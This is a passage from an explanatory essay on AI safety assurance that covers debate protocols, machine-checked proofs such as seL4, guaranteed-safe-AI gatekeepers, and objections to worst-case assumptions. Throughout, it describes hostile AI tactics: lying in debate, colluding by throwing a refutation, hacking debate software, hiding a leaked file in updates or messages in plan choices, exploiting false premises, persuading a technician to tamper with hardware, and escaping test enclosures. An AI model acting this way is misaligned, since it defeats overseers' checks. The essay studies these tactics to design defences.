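Proof systems divide in the same way. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) distinguishes *statistical* soundness, which holds against a cheating prover with unlimited computation, from *computational* soundness, which holds only against cheating provers that run in polynomial time. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computational soundness is the weaker guarantee, but it can take fewer rounds. In one of the paper's settings, the statistically sound protocol needs more rounds for deeper computations, while the computationally sound one needs a constant number.

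A system that makes no mistakes still runs on a physical computer, so computational soundness may be enough under the flawless-system assumption. But computational soundness depends on nobody having a fast way to solve problems such as factoring the large numbers used in RSA, and mathematicians haven't proved that no fast method exists. If a flawless system could find one, and using it would serve the system's plan, the system would use it.

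### A debate in front of a weak judge

The graph protocol checks an exact mathematical claim, but whether a contract is fair or a plan is acceptable depends on human judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue about such questions. Each system gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win this zero-sum game.

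The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and his co-authors think should be tested in each setting. They also proved a theorem about an idealised version in which a polynomial-time procedure replaces the human judge. The theorem concerns *PSPACE*, the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer if both sides play optimally.

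Counting primes shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose a debater, Ada, claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Her opponent, Ben, knows the second figure is false and picks that half. Ada divides it again, and Ben again picks the part with the false count. After four choices, they reach a single number, 15. Ada has to say it is prime, and the judge can check that it isn't.

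For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, Ben makes 100 choices, and the judge still tests only one number. The general proof uses the same alternation. Let q be the question, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the statements, and H the judge's verdict. The answer is yes if Ada can win whatever Ben replies:

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

A textbook result shows that every PSPACE question can be posed as a debate with a polynomial number of statements. A judge who hears no statements can answer only the questions it can work out alone. With one statement, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check once found.

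For exact questions, a single prover can do as much as debate, since interactive proofs with one prover also cover all of PSPACE. Chen and colleagues explain that debate's theorem still holds when the calculation consults a black box, such as a person's opinion, whereas the single-prover theorem does not. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of bits a judge must inspect can grow with only the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of bits. The paper also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power when it describes which questions debate can settle.

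### Flawless play as a premise

Assuming the AI makes no mistakes is usually the cautious choice. The debate theorem is an exception, because the proof needs Ben to find the lie every time. If he picks a half that Ada counted correctly, she can tell the truth from then on and win.

Suppose Ben makes the right choice 99% of the time. If he has to make 100 right choices in a row to catch Ada's lie, he catches it only about 37% of the time. The chances of getting each step right multiply, so a long refutation is unlikely to succeed, just as a long harmful plan looks unlikely to succeed.

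A cautious analysis would assume a flawless liar and a fallible honest debater. The theorem does not cover this case, which is Garrabrant's worry about relative scale. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system can play optimally. They hope that debaters who come close will also try to be honest, but describe this hope as far from a solid argument.

The theorem also assumes that each debater tries to win, so it belongs to the intended-goal reading. Under the hostile reading, Ben may want Ada's lie to succeed and deliberately pick the wrong half. Irving and his co-authors consider a related failure, in which a misaligned debater hacks the debate software so that both sides win forever. Ben could win by reporting the attempt, but he would do so only if he still wanted to win by the rules.

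By contrast, the soundness of the graph protocol doesn't depend on any prover's goals. The protocol needs an honest prover only to get true claims accepted.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even two flawless debaters can fail to achieve what the theorem guarantees if their computing power is limited. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even though both sides knew the conclusion was wrong. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

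Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know it has smaller factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. One of those statements must be false. But an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also find the factors, which nobody knows how to do with a realistic amount of computing. As the debate narrows the range, the honest debater has to guess about a thousand times in a row.

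An honest debater can lose even if he makes no mistakes and uses his computer as well as anyone knows how. The debate theorem therefore depends on the debaters having unlimited computation as well as flawless execution. A dishonest debater can win without knowing where the flaw in his own argument is.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge. The honest debater could point out that checking the proof of the fast test is much easier than finding the factors, so failing to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find the factors. In the physics debates, they saw no such way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and a dishonest critic could always say that they probably contained an error somewhere.

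Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 100 steps at random will find the flaw 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, every step the judge checks is true, just as it would be in a sound argument. If any failure of the argument required at least 500 false steps, the same 100 checks would find a flaw in a failed argument more than 99% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. For debaters limited to polynomial time, this narrows the claims debate can settle from PSPACE to roughly those that someone can prove in writing at a manageable length. They think many important decisions can't be justified this way, partly because an expert's reasons may depend on experience that is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

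### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden flaws by requiring the whole argument in writing. In one version, the first debater writes out every step, and the second points to a step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, even if the argument has 10,000 steps and an honest critic has to go through all of them.

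The honest debater now needs only polynomial time, while the liar may have unlimited computation. The extra computation doesn't help the liar, because the critic can find any false step in the written argument. For exact yes-or-no judgements, the honest side always wins. This setup is much closer to the cautious assumption that a flawless liar faces an opponent of modest ability, though one of the two debaters still has to follow the honest strategy.

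Human judgements are rarely exact, so the paper has a second protocol for judgements that vary from person to person. In its example, an AI reviews studies on caffeine and learning, and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a serious flaw in one study. If the other AI disputes the estimate, human raters settle it. The number of judgements needed depends on K, a measure of how far the final answer can shift when individual judgements shift a little, and not on the length of the review.

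A constant can still be large, and the protocol as printed requires roughly 20 million samples of the disputed judgement when K = 1. The paper's computer-checked version uses different constants. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

The main restriction is that there must be a complete argument that people could check step by step if they had enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this requirement may be too strict. An argument may be short when an AI can judge its steps, but too long for the AI to write out when every step must be simple enough for a person to judge. The proof also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are systematically wrong about some questions.

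### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol that returns to short debates exploring only part of an argument. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true and which combinations are likely, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. Human judgement settles the last round.

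Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator says that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be it, so it gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim, which needs all ten, no chance. The prover needs to pick a subclaim whose estimate is badly wrong, but it will probably pick a true one, for which 90% is off by only 0.1. It therefore earns little, and the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

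The theorem shows that an honest prover that can answer all of its own subclaims wins against an estimator of any power, provided that its argument is *stable*. It also shows that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low even if the argument is unstable, but the estimator may need more computing power than the prover has. The protection against lies therefore depends on the prover's ability, and would not hold against a prover with unlimited computation.

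Stability limits how much small errors can add up. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the main claim has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that all have to be right, a 1% chance of error in each step could make failure certain, so ρ is 100. The protocol may reject a correct argument as fragile as this proof, because it can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

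Stable arguments make training much faster. If every claim splits into ten subclaims and the debate goes five levels deep, an opponent who picks subclaims at random finds a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With ρ = 4, prover-estimator training needs on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal. But for q subclaims per round, the theorem's limit on the estimator's computation includes the factor q × 2³ᵠ, which is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. Effort is therefore "comparable" only if claims are split into very few parts.

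The proof shows that a good estimator exists, not that training will find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct theirs by a procedure that nobody could run, because it requires the true answers. Their guarantee is also an average over a given range of questions. If training produces nearly optimal play and the other conditions hold, the prover is right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of those questions. With ε at 1%, nearly one answer in 20 could be wrong, and the theorem doesn't identify which. A hostile system that can choose where to be wrong may need only a few wrong answers.

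An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error. Debaters might hide information in how they phrase their subclaims, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

### Doing without an honest opponent

All of these debate results need one debater to argue honestly. Chen, Kalai and Xi avoid this by using a single prover. They assume that the result is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same if a small share of the human judgements behind it change. To get a false result accepted, a prover must falsify more than that share, and the verifier can catch it with spot checks. If the share is 5%, 100 checks will expose it more than 99% of the time, as in the argument with 500 false steps.

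Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Chen and her co-authors cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every calculation that relies on a black box. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. For example, a single clause in a contract can ruin the buyer, and spot checks would probably miss it. Asking several raters the same question and taking the majority answer could make some tasks more robust, but only if the raters don't make the same mistake.

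### A true answer is not yet restraint

Even if one of these methods works perfectly and the judge never accepts a false answer, the system may still do harm. For example, the judge would accept a correct recipe for a poison. Also, in the original proposal, the debate takes place during training, and in ordinary use the system gives its answer without a debate. A system that can tell training from ordinary use may be honest only when it expects an opponent.

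Barnes and Christiano argue that true answers would help. If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, and has to report those consequences truthfully, a supervisor can foresee the harm and train the model not to make harmful plans. This works for harm that the model knows about, and only if somebody asks the right question and acts on the answer.

For systems that act in the world, Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate for each action. Let e be the probability that the judge wrongly accepts a harmful action as harmless. Let b be the probability that harm comes about in some other way, either through an action that nobody asked about or because the system goes ahead after a refusal. Then

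P(harm) ≤ e + b

Soundness limits e but not b. In the leaked-file example, a debate that stopped nearly every harmful software update would still leave the agent free to use email, so the risk would fall only from 40% to 5%. Any further reduction would have to come from the email filter or from proofs about the software the agent acts through.

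## Machine-checked proofs about the software around a system

An AI agent acts through ordinary software. To read a file, send an email or start a program, it has to go through the operating system, which can refuse. If people can prove that this software enforces its rules, they have a limit on what the agent can do that doesn't depend on its goals, its skill or a judge's opinion of its claims.

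### What a machine-checked proof establishes

People write a machine-checked proof in a formal language, so that a computer program called a *proof checker* can test every step against the rules of logic. A theorem about a program usually has this form:

if A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ all hold, then for every input x, the program's behaviour on x satisfies S

Each A is a premise about something outside the proof, such as the processor or the compiler (the tool that translates source code into machine instructions). S is the *specification*, a formal description of what the program should do.

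Testing can't cover every input. For example, a program that returns the larger of two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. A proof that the program is correct needs only two cases, one where the first number is at least as large as the second and one where it's smaller.

The theorem is only as good as S. Suppose S requires only that the result be at least as large as both inputs. A program that always returns the largest 64-bit number satisfies S but is useless.

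People don't have to trust whoever wrote a machine-checked proof, because a correct checker rejects an invalid proof even if a flawless and hostile AI wrote it. This is the same kind of protection as an interactive proof that is sound against any prover. A universal safety checker is impossible, but this method doesn't need one, since people can refuse to run any program that comes without a proof.

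### The seL4 kernel

The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

The kernel had 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written for one type of processor. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, reports that it took 200,000 lines of proof to cover 7,500 lines of the C code, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including the design of the kernel and a good deal of new research.

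The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification describes the effect of each request a program can make. A more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code adds everything needed to run fast. Klein and his co-authors proved that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one allows. Many properties proved about the abstract specification therefore also hold for the code.

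About 80% of the properties the team proved were about preserving *invariants*, facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, a kernel might keep a queue in which every entry links to the entries before and after it. To prove that the links always match, the team would have to show that no other part of the kernel can damage them by accident.

The 2009 theorem covered only the C code, so it assumed that the compiler was correct. According to the seL4 project, later proofs show that the machine code behaves as the C code does, which removes that assumption. Others show that the kernel prevents a program from changing data or learning other programs' information without authorisation, and from interfering with their use of resources. Another proof covers the software that sets up these permissions when the computer starts. Not every proof is available for every processor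 and configuration.

In the example of the leaked file, the company could run its agent on such a kernel and give it no access to email or the web. The theorems would then cover every program the agent could write, however clever. But the agent's job requires permission to submit software updates, and the theorems limit only unauthorised actions. The agent would still hide the file in an update and succeed 40% of the time.

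In more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009, the project has found no functional defects in the verified code. It has found small defects in the unverified start-up code and in its assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. This is the project's own account, but it fits the theorem, which assumes that the start-up code, the hardware and the compiler work correctly.

### The published premises

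The project publishes its premises in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. There are seven:

| Premise | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | The assembly code, about 340 lines for ARM processors, is correct |
| Hardware | The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Hardware management | The code that manages caches and address translation is correct |
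| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines of code load the kernel and leave it in a correct starting state |
| Virtual memory | The team found all the conditions that the kernel must meet for its own use of memory to be predictable |
| Direct memory access | Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly |
| Side channels | The model includes every channel through which information can leak (needed only for secrecy) |

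The proof also relies on the logic being consistent and the proof checker having checked this proof correctly. According to the project, both are much safer assumptions than the premises about the machine.

It also acknowledges that the side-channel premise is false. The model leaves out timing, so the proof does not rule out one program learning something about another from how long an operation takes. The secrecy theorem is still valid, but only for the channels in the model. The smart cards that leaked their keys through their power consumption had the same problem.

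A proof also does not guarantee that the specification captures what people want. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that a formal proof establishes exactly what its authors stated, which may differ from what they meant.

### Ten premises and a system that finds every gap

The theorem already covers every program that could run on the kernel, so assuming a flawless system does nothing to its logic. The assumption matters when a premise is false:

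P(harm) = P(a premise is false) × P(the system finds and uses the gap, given that there is one)

For this calculation, a premise counts as false only if its failure gives the system a way to cause the harm. A cosmic ray that changes one bit of memory breaks the hardware premise, but a hostile system can't cause that.

For most software, the second factor is small, because few users look for gaps and most of those who do fail to find one. It is 1 for a flawless hostile system with full knowledge, and somewhere in between for one without full knowledge. Such a system may be unable to learn which premise is false, but it will investigate whenever that improves its chances.

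Suppose a safety argument has ten independent premises, each 99% likely to hold. For seL4, the ten could be the seven in the table, the two about logic and the checker, and the premise that the specification rules out the harm people are worried about. The 99% is invented, and the real premises are not equally doubtful. All ten hold with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so there is a 9.6% chance that at least one is false. The risk is about 0.1% if the system would find a gap one time in a hundred, and 9.6% if it would always find it.

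| Chance that each premise holds | Risk if the system finds a gap 1 time in 100 | Risk if it always finds the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

To get the risk from a flawless system back down to 0.1%, the developers would have to make each premise a hundred times less likely to be false. This result depends little on whether the premises are independent. If they tended to be false together, the chance that at least one is false could be as low as 1%, but it can't exceed 10% however the premises are related.

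The lower figure also rises with repeated runs, because a false premise stays false from one run to the next. If a gap exists and the system has a 1% chance of finding it in each run, it has a 63% chance of finding it within 100 runs. The total risk is then about 6%, and it rises towards 9.6% with more runs. In 2026, AI agents under test left enclosures meant to hold them, so a developer needs good evidence before assuming the second factor is small.

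A hostile system may also be able to make a premise false. "Nobody has tampered with the hardware" depends partly on what people do, and a system that can persuade a technician to connect a device may be able to make it false. A 99% estimate that the premise holds, based on computers that never ran such a system, would then be too high. Developers should therefore prefer premises that the system cannot influence.

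A machine-checked proof can also establish a premise, so that it no longer has to be assumed, as the seL4 team's did for the compiler. If ten premises are each 99% likely to hold, proving one reduces the risk from a flawless system from 9.6% to 8.6%. Proving a weaker premise reduces the risk more. If nine premises are 99% likely to hold and the tenth only 80%, the risk is 27%. Making the nine certain would reduce it only to 20%, while raising the tenth to 99% would reduce it to 9.6%.

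### From software to the world

The seL4 theorems concern what a computer does, but most people care about what happens as a result. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of methods that would extend proofs to the effects of AI systems on the world. They call it *guaranteed safe AI*, and it has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
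- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which checks that the AI, or a plan it proposes, meets the specification according to the world model.

The verifier might produce a proof that harm never happens in the model, or only a proven upper limit on its probability. If M is the world model, the second kind of guarantee is

P(harm | plan, M) ≤ ε

The AI itself can be a black box. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by Nora Ammann, her co-author Steve Omohundro describes a *gatekeeper* between the AI and the world. The AI must supply a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification, and the gatekeeper allows the plan only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof takes little computation, even when the proof was hard to find.

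The approach suits the hostile reading because the gatekeeper applies the same test to every plan, regardless of the AI's goals. Max Tegmark, another co-author, says in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that harm should be impossible according to the laws of physics, which no AI can break, however clever.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven to follow soundly from fundamental physics rank above those. Engineers already build adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but this may be impossible for a whole economy or for the people who use an AI.

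### The world model as the weak premise

The most common objection is that the guarantee applies to M rather than to the world. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology, let alone the data needed to apply them to a particular human body.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If proofs removed all of the software risk, the failure rate would fall only from 50% to 40%.

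Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined to co-author the 2024 paper, makes a similar complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can include an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. Formal-methods researchers call a model that includes everything the real system might do, and possibly more, a *sound overapproximation*. The verifier has to show that a plan is safe in every case the model allows.

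For example, suppose a tank is at 40 degrees and must not exceed 80. In one model, each unit of heating adds exactly 5 degrees, so the gatekeeper allows plans of up to 8 units. In a more cautious model, each unit adds between 3 and 8 degrees, so the gatekeeper allows at most 5 units. If each unit really adds 6 degrees, a plan allowed under the exact model can heat the tank to 88 degrees, while plans allowed under the cautious model heat it to at most 70. However, under the cautious model the gatekeeper also blocks a plan of 6 units, which would have been safe.

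If each unit really adds 9 degrees, even the cautious model is wrong, and 5 units heat the tank to 85 degrees. An AI that picked a random amount between 0 and 5 units would overheat the tank about one time in nine. A hostile AI that knows the true figure would ask for 5 units every time, and its proof would still be valid. The guarantee against a flawless system therefore depends entirely on whether the model's range includes the true figure.

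Dalrymple and colleagues offer a formula for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a policy with a proof of safety over n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A hostile system makes ε hard to estimate because it can steer towards situations in which the model is wrong. Measuring the model's errors in ordinary use would then give too low a figure.

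### Monitors, backups and other replies

Proponents have ways to keep n small. A developer can prove safety for a short period and require a new proof before the system continues. A developer can also pair the AI with a simple, cautious backup controller. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the AI's next move or two, which is much easier than proving that the AI is safe indefinitely.

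Ammann also recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. In the tank, the first unit of heating would raise the temperature to 49 degrees, but the cautious model allows at most 48. The monitor would detect the mismatch and switch to the backup, even if the AI were hostile. The switch would come too late only if the harm itself were the first visible sign of error.

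Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but argues that they would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too strong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and a monitor checks whether it is. The objection is fairer as a complaint about the word "guaranteed", which readers may take to mean unconditional.

An AI could also hide a message in its choice among acceptable plans. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that only one plan meets the specification. The AI can then either give that plan or decline to answer, so each reply carries at most one bit of information. If this is too strict, designers can instead limit the number of acceptable plans.

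Dalrymple and colleagues add two more general replies. One is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a defender's model has to be right about every route to the harm, while an attacker needs an accurate model of only one. Even if an AI had a good enough model, people might be unable to extract or check it.

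The other reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because people can test and improve an assumption only if they know about it, but making an assumption explicit does not make it more likely to be true.

Ammann limits her claims to fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not think the approach suits chatbots, or AI systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles. A system with full knowledge would already know those principles, so her claims do not cover it.

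### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The main attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, who led it at first, had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work, but cancelled this in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

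ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat. That plan depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers disproved. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

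In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan for the programme, that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. By then ARIA had decided to move the £18 million meant for specialised AI to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. The choice of cybersecurity follows HACMS, an earlier American programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The testers were skilled but could make mistakes, so the result is better evidence about the second factor in the risk calculation than about whether every premise was true.

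For the wider world, the proposal is still mostly a plan. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes a vision for future research in which AI agents learn formally verifiable world models. Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe to rely on. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates.

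Proofs about software have better prospects because their premises are fewer and more specific, but they take a lot of work. At seL4's ratio of 27 lines of proof per line of code, a million-line program would need 27 million lines of proof. AI could do much of that work, and the proof checker would catch mistakes in the proofs but not a bad specification. If a hostile AI wrote both the specification and the program, it could write a specification that doesn't mention the harm and then supply a valid proof that the program meets it. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, and the programme spends part of its money on tools that help people audit them.

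## When the assumption asks too much

Assuming that a system makes no mistakes removes weak premises from a safety argument, but it can also remove premises that developers have good reason to rely on. Some researchers therefore object to the test, arguing that a standard no real safeguard can meet does not help developers choose among the safeguards they have.

### Problems that nobody can solve

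Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis about worst-case assumptions, raised this objection in a comment on Shlegeris's essay about them. He expected most such assumptions to make the alignment problem impossible. He was more hopeful that assumptions based on experiments would still hold for much more capable systems. He saw some use for worst-case assumptions, but thought researchers should choose carefully where to make them.

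Steinhardt gave the example of a project at Redwood Research, where Shlegeris worked, to make language models reliable against an opponent who searches for inputs that make them fail. He thought nobody could make a model fully robust with the techniques of the time. He expected even a fairly restricted opponent to beat any model that kept its accuracy on ordinary inputs. He still liked the project because he thought the researchers would learn from trying.

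Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose a program has seen ten emails labelled as spam or not spam and must label an eleventh. The first ten labels are consistent with either answer, so an opponent who can choose the correct answer can make any prediction wrong. Researchers therefore have to assume limits on what the opponent controls, and those assumptions may be false. Steinhardt once designed a method that made very few statistical assumptions and assumed the worst about everything else. Even those few assumptions were unrealistic, and the method was too brittle to use.

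Another commenter replied that researchers can ask for something weaker. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but a forecaster can guarantee low *regret*, which measures how much worse it does than the best of a fixed set of advisers. A standard method gives each adviser a weight, lowers the weight after each mistake, and follows an adviser picked at random in proportion to the weights. With N advisers and T predictions, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most

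√(T × ln N / 2)

With ten advisers and 10,000 predictions, that is about 107 extra mistakes. If the best adviser makes 2,000 mistakes, the forecaster expects at most 2,107, even if an opponent who knows the method chooses every outcome. As with the coin in the graph protocol, the opponent must not see the random choice in advance. If all ten advisers are bad, the guarantee still allows the forecaster to make many mistakes.

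The commenter hoped it would be similarly sensible to ask that a robot not deliberately kill anyone in the worst case, but said nobody yet knew whether this was feasible.

### The best plan for the worst case

Even when people can find the plan that does best in the worst case, they may not want it. In an invented example, a company is deciding how to use an AI agent:

| Plan | Value if the agent behaves as in tests | Value if the agent only wastes time | Highest chance of catastrophe |
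|---|---|---|---|
| Don't use it | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Let it draft code for people to check | 60 | −5 | 0.01% |
| Give it full access | 100 | −5 | 40% |

A company that wants the best possible worst case will not use the agent at all, and will give up a likely gain of 60 to avoid a possible loss of 5. If it rules out any plan with more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and then picks the remaining plan with the highest average value, it will let the agent draft code. Under this rule, not using the agent would make more sense only if the company were more than 92% sure that the agent would waste everybody's time.

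The worst-case demand applies only to catastrophe, and developers can judge everything else by averages, which answers much of the objection. The omnipotence test is already limited in this way, and Yudkowsky's second line of defence assumes the system has only realistic powers.

However, somebody still has to establish the 0.01% figure. If the system had power over every outcome, the figure would be 100% for this plan and any other that involves running the system. Assuming flawless execution can cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose one filter stops 99% of the attempts that current agents make and another stops half, but a flawless agent would find a hole in each. Both filters then score zero on the test, although a developer who has to buy one this week should buy the first.

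A standard between the average and the worst case would distinguish these filters. Engineers who run websites often promise that 99% of pages will load within a certain time. A developer could similarly require a safeguard to hold against all but the most capable 1% of the systems it might plausibly face. This works when chance determines which system turns up, but a system that can look for the conditions in which the safeguard fails may end up in the excluded 1% far more often.

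### The cost of refusing

A safety case only has to show that a system is safe enough for its stated use. An argument can meet that standard and still fail when tested against a system that makes no mistakes, and rejecting the argument may be worse than accepting it.

Suppose using a medical AI for a year would save 1,000 lives but might cause an accident that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss exceeds the gain only if the chance of an accident is above 1%. If good evidence puts the chance at 0.1%, the expected loss is 100 lives, so refusing to use the system would lead to 900 more expected deaths than using it. An evaluator who sets the chance to 100%, because a flawless hostile system could cause the accident, will refuse to use the AI regardless of the evidence.

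If the estimate of 0.1% could be wrong by a factor of 20, the expected loss could be 2,000 lives, and the evaluator would be right to refuse. The assumption is therefore most useful when the possible loss is very large and the evidence about the system's shortcomings is poor.

Developers already accept false alarms and slower releases for the sake of safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards, while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests its filters flag. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases.

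### Whether there has to be an adversary

A deeper objection is that safety may not require protection against a hostile system if people can avoid building one. The 2019 essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* set off a debate about this. It responded to alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who had argued that people build useful things by understanding how they work. In his view, understanding AI better mainly makes people more likely to build systems that do what they want.

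The essay accepts this for most engineering but not for AI. Unlike a faulty bridge, an AI with a design fault may look for further faults, hide them, and wait for a chance to use them all. People who fix each problem as they notice it assume that nothing powerful is searching for the next one.

The essay illustrates the difference with prisoners who do maintenance work in a prison's offices. If guards start watching one office, they can reward good work there, and the prisoners become more useful. But prisoners who want to dig a tunnel will dig it in another office. Suppose there are 20 offices and the guards watch 19. They will catch 95% of tunnels if the prisoners choose an office at random, and none if the prisoners know which office is unwatched. Seeing more of what an AI is doing could likewise make it more useful without making it secure.

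Shah replied that a powerful adversary might never arise. People might agree not to build the most dangerous systems, or capable systems might not have explicit goals. AI might make people more capable at the same pace, or each generation of safe systems might help design the next. He also mentioned that ad hoc fixes might be enough, but he liked that argument least.

Developers would still need very low failure rates, because a single random failure could produce an adversary they could not correct. But the checks would not have to withstand an adversary's attack. Suppose a developer trains 100 systems, each with a 1% chance of becoming hostile, and a detector misses 1% of the hostile ones. The chance that at least one hostile system goes undetected is about 1%. If every hostile system could fool the detector, the chance would be about 63%. Shah's position therefore depends on catching a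 hostile system before it can fight back. He said he was assuming gradual progress and would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump in ability.

Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky also wants people to avoid creating an adversary rather than fight one. But he thinks avoiding it is most of the difficulty, so he rejects any safety method that assumes it will be easy. Shah agreed that a method without that assumption would be better, other things being equal. But he expected such a method to take more time and effort, and thought the delay might leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. So the two sides differ mainly about how fast abilities will grow and how much time people have.

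Shah also hoped that smaller failures would reveal dangers nobody had imagined. Sceptics in later discussions went further and argued that nobody is entitled to worry about a specific danger without a real example of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures of the kind Shah had in mind. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access. OpenAI did learn from failures it could survive, but the gaps in its earlier tests are a reason to be careful with any argument that relies on measured behaviour alone.

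### The opponent in nuclear security

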